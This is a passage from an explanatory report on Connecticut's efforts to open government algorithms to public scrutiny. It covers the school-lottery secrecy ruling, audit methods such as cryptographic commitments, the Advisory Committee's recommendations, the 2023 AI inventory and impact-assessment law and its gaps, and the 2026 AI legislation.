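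The lottery ruling changes little for most algorithms, because most agencies are not defending a lawsuit over what their software does. DAS could not use the ruling to keep hiring software secret unless there was a relevant case. But an agency that runs prisons or child protection under a court-supervised settlement could make the same argument as CSDE. These are often agencies whose past conduct led to a lawsuit, so the public has particular reason to want to see how they make decisions.

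The secrecy should eventually end, whereas a trade secret can last as long as it keeps its value. If the ten years run from the 2022 injunction to March 2032, a child who started kindergarten in fall 2022 will be in ninth grade when they end. New litigation could extend the wait.

### Is source code worth the fight?

The main argument for using records laws on algorithms is that the work doesn't fall only on the people harmed. A person who loses home care or a job because of a program can sue, but may not be able to afford a lawyer or a technical expert. Anyone can file a records request, harmed or not, and others affected by the program can use whatever is released. Requests can also reveal contracts in which an agency promised a vendor broad secrecy. The lottery case only partly supports this argument. A single requester obtained some documents and a unanimous ruling from the Commission,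 but still didn't have the formula after four years.

Computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

The lottery shows why disclosing the code may not be enough. The priorities that determine who gets a seat may be in a separate settings file, and the published code may not be the version that ran. Staff can also override the computer. State auditors found that officials had sometimes bypassed the lottery to admit particular students, according to Inside Investigator, and nobody could have discovered that by reading the code.

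Code may also be unnecessary, because there are other ways to check that an agency followed its rules. One method that Kroll and co-authors discuss is a cryptographic commitment, which could work like this for a lottery:

1. Before the draw, the agency fixes its rules and the random number that will break ties. It runs both through a mathematical function that produces a short code, a kind of fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint.
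2. The agency runs the lottery.
3. An auditor then receives the rules and the random number in confidence, checks that they produce the published fingerprint, and reruns the lottery to see whether each child got the right seat.

If the agency had changed a priority after seeing the applications, the fingerprints would not match. The agency could still try many random numbers in advance and pick one that favored a certain child, so part of the number should come from a source it does not control, such as a public dice roll on the day. Even then, the auditor would learn only that the agency followed its rules. The public would still need to know the rules to debate whether they are fair.

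The objection is a good one against asking only for source code, but Solow-Niederman and the clinic both asked for much more. The most useful records for the lottery would be the priorities and their weights, the results by school and type of applicant, and a log of every placement that staff changed by hand. Results can be useful even without the formula. CT Mirror used figures that the department gave it in 2018 to tell which schools applicants were almost certain to get into and which they were unlikely to get into. CSDE more recently announced that it met placement demand for 96 percent of Hartford families who applied to go outside the city's school system, but that figure does not show how the lottery chose among them.

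For the programs at DCF and DAS, the equivalent records would be a list of the inputs, any validation studies, error rates for different groups, and the contract. A vendor could object to releasing some of these, since the statute lists "cost data" as a possible trade secret and a competitor could benefit from a study showing that a product works badly. But the clinic learned roughly what CSDE had paid for its system, and an agency's own count of how often a program was wrong would reveal very little that a rival could copy.

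## What did the report propose, and what has Connecticut adopted?

Connecticut has adopted part of what the clinic wanted. A 2023 law requires state agencies to list the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use and to assess new ones for discrimination before using them. Agencies don't have to publish the assessments, and the law did not change FOIA's exemptions. In May 2026, the state's list included none of the three programs the clinic asked about.

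### The clinic's proposals

No published account appears to give the white paper's recommendations in full. The best guide to what the clinic wanted is the opinion article that Venkatachalam wrote for CT Mirror after DAS refused the clinic's request. Venkatachalam favored laws requiring agencies to assess how their algorithms affect fairness and bias and to publish the results, with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a model. Venkatachalam also called for limits on trade secret claims over government algorithms, citing an Idaho law that bars anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk assessment tool from asserting trade secret protection.

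Venkatachalam acknowledged that without secrecy, companies may not build useful programs because anyone could copy them. Some of those programs could reduce bias, such as a hiring algorithm by MIT researchers that can improve the quality and diversity of hires. But Venkatachalam also argued that people work on removing bias because they have seen evidence of it, and that developers may have no reason to look for faults that nobody else can find. This argument supports publishing test results more than publishing formulas, and Venkatachalam conceded that full transparency may not be feasible. Impact assessments are in effect a compromise, since the vendor keeps its code secret and the public learns how the program affects people.

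### The Advisory Committee's recommendations

Venkatachalam spoke for the clinic on September 8, 2022, at the first of four briefings held by the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. Venkatachalam described a court case in which defendants had asked what factors a sentencing program relied on. The court held that the program was a trade secret, and that keeping it secret did not violate due process because a judge made the final decision. If other courts reason this way, people who want to see such factors will need a change in the law.

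The committee published its recommendations in two steps. Its interim memo, *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms in Connecticut* (2023), came out in January so that legislators would have it early in their session. The committee asked for these changes:

- checks for built-in bias before an agency starts using a system
- continuing independent audits, with public reports that include test results for different groups
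- a revised FOIA that explicitly covers data about agencies' algorithms
- a way for people to opt out, and an appeal to a human decision-maker
- a ban on sharing or selling personal data without permission.

The March report added proposals for a public dashboard of the agencies that use automated decision-making and for people from the groups most at risk to help monitor the programs. The committee softened its position on appeals slightly, and would let an agency publicly explain why an opt-out was not possible. To support having a human fallback, it gave an example from the pandemic, when people in many states had to verify their identity through outside companies to get benefits. The facial recognition software had trouble with darker skin, and some people waited up to ten hours for a human to handle their case.

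### How much influence did the study have?

Inside Investigator reported that some of the committee's findings and recommendations used data from the clinic's study. The committee's footnotes support a weaker claim, since they cite Venkatachalam for examples from outside Connecticut, such as Amazon's hiring program, and DesRoches and Murphy for how Connecticut agencies answer records requests. The clinic's findings may have reached the committee through DesRoches, who had written about them.

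The clinic very likely had some influence on the 2023 law. The best evidence comes from the law's chief sponsor, Senator James Maroney, who said that it drew on recommendations by scholars at Yale and other universities and on a similar 2021 law in Vermont, according to News from the States' *AI is used widely, but lawmakers have set few rules*. The article does not report that Maroney named the clinic, but it describes the clinic's request to DCF and credits the law partly to the legacy of the child-risk program.

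The Advisory Committee's March report mostly agreed with the legislature's General Law Committee, which had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The General Law Committee approved Senate Bill 1103, which included an inventory of automated systems, by 23 votes to 0 on March 9. The Advisory Committee approved its report a week later, and its January memo had not asked for a public list. McGuire, the Advisory Committee's chair, said in April that the bill had "many of the facets" the committee wanted.

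### How the bill got smaller

The bill that left the General Law Committee was much broader than the enacted law. An earlier Connecticut General Assembly draft defined an automated decision system as "any machine-based system" of a certain kind, and separately covered systems that gave officials information material to a decision. The bill would also have created an AI officer, a second officer to compile the inventory, and an advisory board.

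One obstacle was the bill's cost, which the legislature's fiscal analysts estimated at about $3.6 million over two years, according to CT News Junkie. Maroney said supporters were looking for savings, perhaps by delaying some deadlines. In May the Senate instead passed an amendment that removed the two officers and the advisory board and replaced "automated systems" with AI in the provisions on inventories and policies, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1103* (2023).

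The estimate fell to a one-time $100,000 for consultants. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2023) projected no cost for DAS to inventory and assess every agency's systems, "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence". This kept the bill's cost low, but DAS would start with no new money for the work. The law would reach very little of what agencies do with software if they had as few AI systems as expected, and DAS would need staff to assess the systems properly if they had more.

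The change from automated systems to AI may leave out the school lottery. Its method, deferred acceptance, follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from past lotteries or make predictions. A lawyer could argue that it still counts as AI under the law, whose loose definition includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". But the state's policy gives officials eight signs to look for, including adapting to new information, making predictions and giving different answers to the same input. An official using that list would probably conclude that the lottery isn't AI. A fixed formula for allocating home care, like the one that may have cut Tammy Dobbs's care by 24 hours a week, could be left out for the same reason.

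### What the 2023 law requires

Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and it became law on June 7, 2023. Some press accounts describe provisions that are not in the final law, such as an Office of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent working group. The duties below come from the enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023).

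By December 31, 2023, DAS had to inventory all AI systems in use at state agencies. It must repeat the inventory every year and publish it on the state's open data portal. Each entry must give the system's name and vendor, its general capabilities and uses, whether it made, informed or materially supported a decision, and whether it had an impact assessment before the agency started using it. The courts have similar duties for their own systems.

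The Office of Policy and Management (OPM), the governor's budget and planning agency, had until February 1, 2024 to write policies on buying, using and assessing AI. Since that date, no agency may start using an AI system without an impact assessment to ensure that the system won't cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on groups such as women or disabled people. An agency can't introduce a system if the agency's head decides that the system will cause either. The Department of Administrative Services (DAS) must keep assessing systems after they are in use.

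These are real duties, and the assessment rule took effect 11 months earlier than the date Maroney had described in April 2023. But nobody outside the executive branch enforces them. The act has no penalties, requires no outside audit, and lets the agency head who wants to use a system decide, at their "discretion", whether it discriminates. DAS, which gave the clinic nothing, now keeps the public list and has to assess its own software as well as other agencies'.

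The act also focuses on discrimination, while the clinic had asked about effectiveness too. According to News from the States, a study in the journal *Child Abuse & Neglect* later found that the child-risk program did not improve outcomes for children. An ineffective program can still comply with the act's ban if it does not discriminate.

OPM's policy partly fills this gap. Under the State of Connecticut's *AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024), an impact assessment should cover accuracy, privacy and transparency as well as fairness, and agencies must repeat it every year. The policy sorts systems into four risk tiers. Low-risk systems may run mostly on their own with human oversight. In high-risk systems, people must keep authority over all consequential decisions. For systems that could do severe or irreversible harm, the policy sets a presumption against use without full human control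 and an AI Board's approval.

The agency, the vendor or a third party can carry out the assessment, so a vendor may assess its own product. Agencies report the results to the AI Board, a group of state officials. The executive branch set up the board in spring 2024, after the legislature had dropped its own advisory board from the bill. The state's chief information officer and chief data officer chair it, according to the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance*. Reporting to the board gives agencies a second opinion from people who understand the technology, but it is not the independent audit that the Advisory Committee recommended.

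The 2023 act also created a working group to advise on AI in state government and on further legislation. At least four of its ten voting members had to represent companies that develop or use AI, or their trade associations. The FOI Commission's director was a nonvoting member. The group was due to report by February 1, 2024, and then dissolve.

### Why it matters that FOIA stayed the same

Maroney said the bill would not address FOIA's exemptions because that change had to come from another legislative committee. Paula Sobral Pearlman, the FOI Commission attorney, still counted the act among the bills passed that year that increase access to public records, because agencies must now publish some information without waiting for a request.

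Someone who learns from the inventory that an agency uses a program still has to file a FOIA request for the price, inputs, test results or contract, and the agency can cite the same exemptions as before. The clinic already knew that DAS had hiring software. An inventory entry would have added only the vendor's name and whether the software had been assessed, and DAS could still have withheld the rest as a trade secret.

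The act helps with requests that fail because nobody wrote anything down. An agency that must assess a system before using it should have a written assessment, and OPM's policy advises agencies to keep these records for as long as they use the system. A requester can ask for the assessment by name. This may be the act's most useful effect on disclosure, although vendors that write their own assessments will probably claim trade secrets in them.

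The court let CSDE withhold the lottery formula because of pending litigation, so rewriting the trade secret exemption would not have made the formula public either. An amendment would have to give the public a right to see an agency's decision rules no matter which exemption the agency cites.

Even modest changes to FOIA were hard to pass in 2023. The Commission's bill would have revised several provisions, including the one on contractors' records. It cleared its committee with no known opposition but died on the Senate calendar because, according to Pearlman, legislators did not push for a vote.

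### What the inventory contains

The state has published the inventory every year. Lists of state publications include the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the state last changed the open-data version on December 8, 2025. The 2026 update is due by the end of December.

A May 2026 copy of the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' web version lists 28 systems. Many are office products, such as Microsoft Teams, Grammarly and Canva. None is for child welfare, the school lottery or hiring state employees. CSDE has two entries, a special education database and a program that scores students' answers on optional tests. The closest thing to a hiring tool helps people without a résumé describe their skills to training providers and future employers.

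DCF's absence makes sense, because it stopped using the Eckerd program in 2019. The lottery probably falls outside the definition of AI. The DAS hiring software may not count as AI, the state may have stopped using it, or DAS may have left it out. DAS can also withhold information that would compromise a system's security, but that is an unlikely reason to omit a hiring program entirely.

The inventory may also omit systems that agencies never submitted for approval. The act covers every AI system "in use", but the State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes a list of "approved" tools and uses.

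The entries are short, and some of the answers are doubtful. DAS marks only one of the 28 systems as decision-making, the security program CrowdStrike. It marks "No" for a program the state treasurer's office uses to look for fraud in claims, and for one the Labor Department uses to search its data for "possible UI Claims", presumably unemployment insurance claims that need a closer look. It also marks "No" for CSDE's program that scores students' answers, which teachers can accept or override. But fraud alerts and test scores plainly inform people's judgment, and the act's question also covers systems that inform decisions. DAS seems to be answering a narrower question about whether the program acts alone. The Labor Department program's entry is only one sentence long, which is too little given what happened in Michigan.

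DAS also reports that all 28 systems had an impact assessment. The state must have used Microsoft Office long before 2024, so that assessment can't have been done before anyone started using it. The "Yes" may refer to newer AI features or to a later review. Without the assessments themselves, readers can't tell whether a "Yes" means months of testing or a completed form.

Vermont's experience was similar. Its first inventory found around a dozen systems, including antivirus software and a tool that evaluates potholes. Lists like these are useful if they show that agencies use AI mainly for harmless tasks, but the programs that worried the clinic made or shaped decisions about children and job applicants. Some of those programs don't need AI.

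The state does not appear to have published an audit of whether agencies comply with the act. The Connecticut Office of Policy and Management is supposed to review its AI policy every year, but in April 2026 its *Policies* still listed the February 2024 version. Reviewers may have seen no need for changes.

### The 2026 laws

Governor Ned Lamont signed a much larger AI law, Senate Bill 5, in late May 2026, after threatening to veto an earlier version in 2025. Parts of the law, formally the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), took effect on October 1. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the laws that took effect that day as new consumer protections, covering subjects such as facial recognition, genetic data and data brokers.

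The provisions closest to the clinic's concerns are about hiring. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, write that employers will have to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions but won't have to assess its risks. The disclosure rules apply to systems deployed from October 1, 2027. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general will enforce them as a matter of unfair trade practices. This method of enforcement suggests that legislators had private employers in mind. It is unclear whether the rules would also cover DAS when it hires state employees.

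The law firm blog Data Privacy + Security Insider lists state agencies' use of AI among the subjects of Senate Bill 5, so agencies may have new duties, but it is not clear what they are or whether the law affects FOIA. A separate 2026 bill would have put a chief data officer in charge of data across executive agencies. LegiPlex's *An Act Addressing Innovations In And The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows no action after a March 27 referral, so the bill probably stalled, although legislators could have moved parts of it into another bill.

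The table compares the main proposals from Venkatachalam's article and the Advisory Committee with what Connecticut has done.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Venkatachalam and the committee | Required before an agency starts using an AI system, since February 2024 |
| Publication of the results | Venkatachalam and the committee | Not required by the 2023 law; the inventory gives only "Yes" or "No" |
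| Limits on trade secret claims | Venkatachalam | Not in the 2023 law; no later change confirmed |
| Explicit FOIA access to data on algorithms | The committee | Not in the 2023 law; no later change confirmed |
| Public list of automated decision-making | The committee | Adopted for AI only; the lottery is not on it |
| Independent audits | The committee | Not required by the 2023 law; agencies or vendors may do the assessments |
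| Opt-out and appeal to a human | The committee | Not in the 2023 law |
| Limits on sharing personal data | The committee | Partly adopted; new state contracts must require businesses to follow the consumer privacy law |
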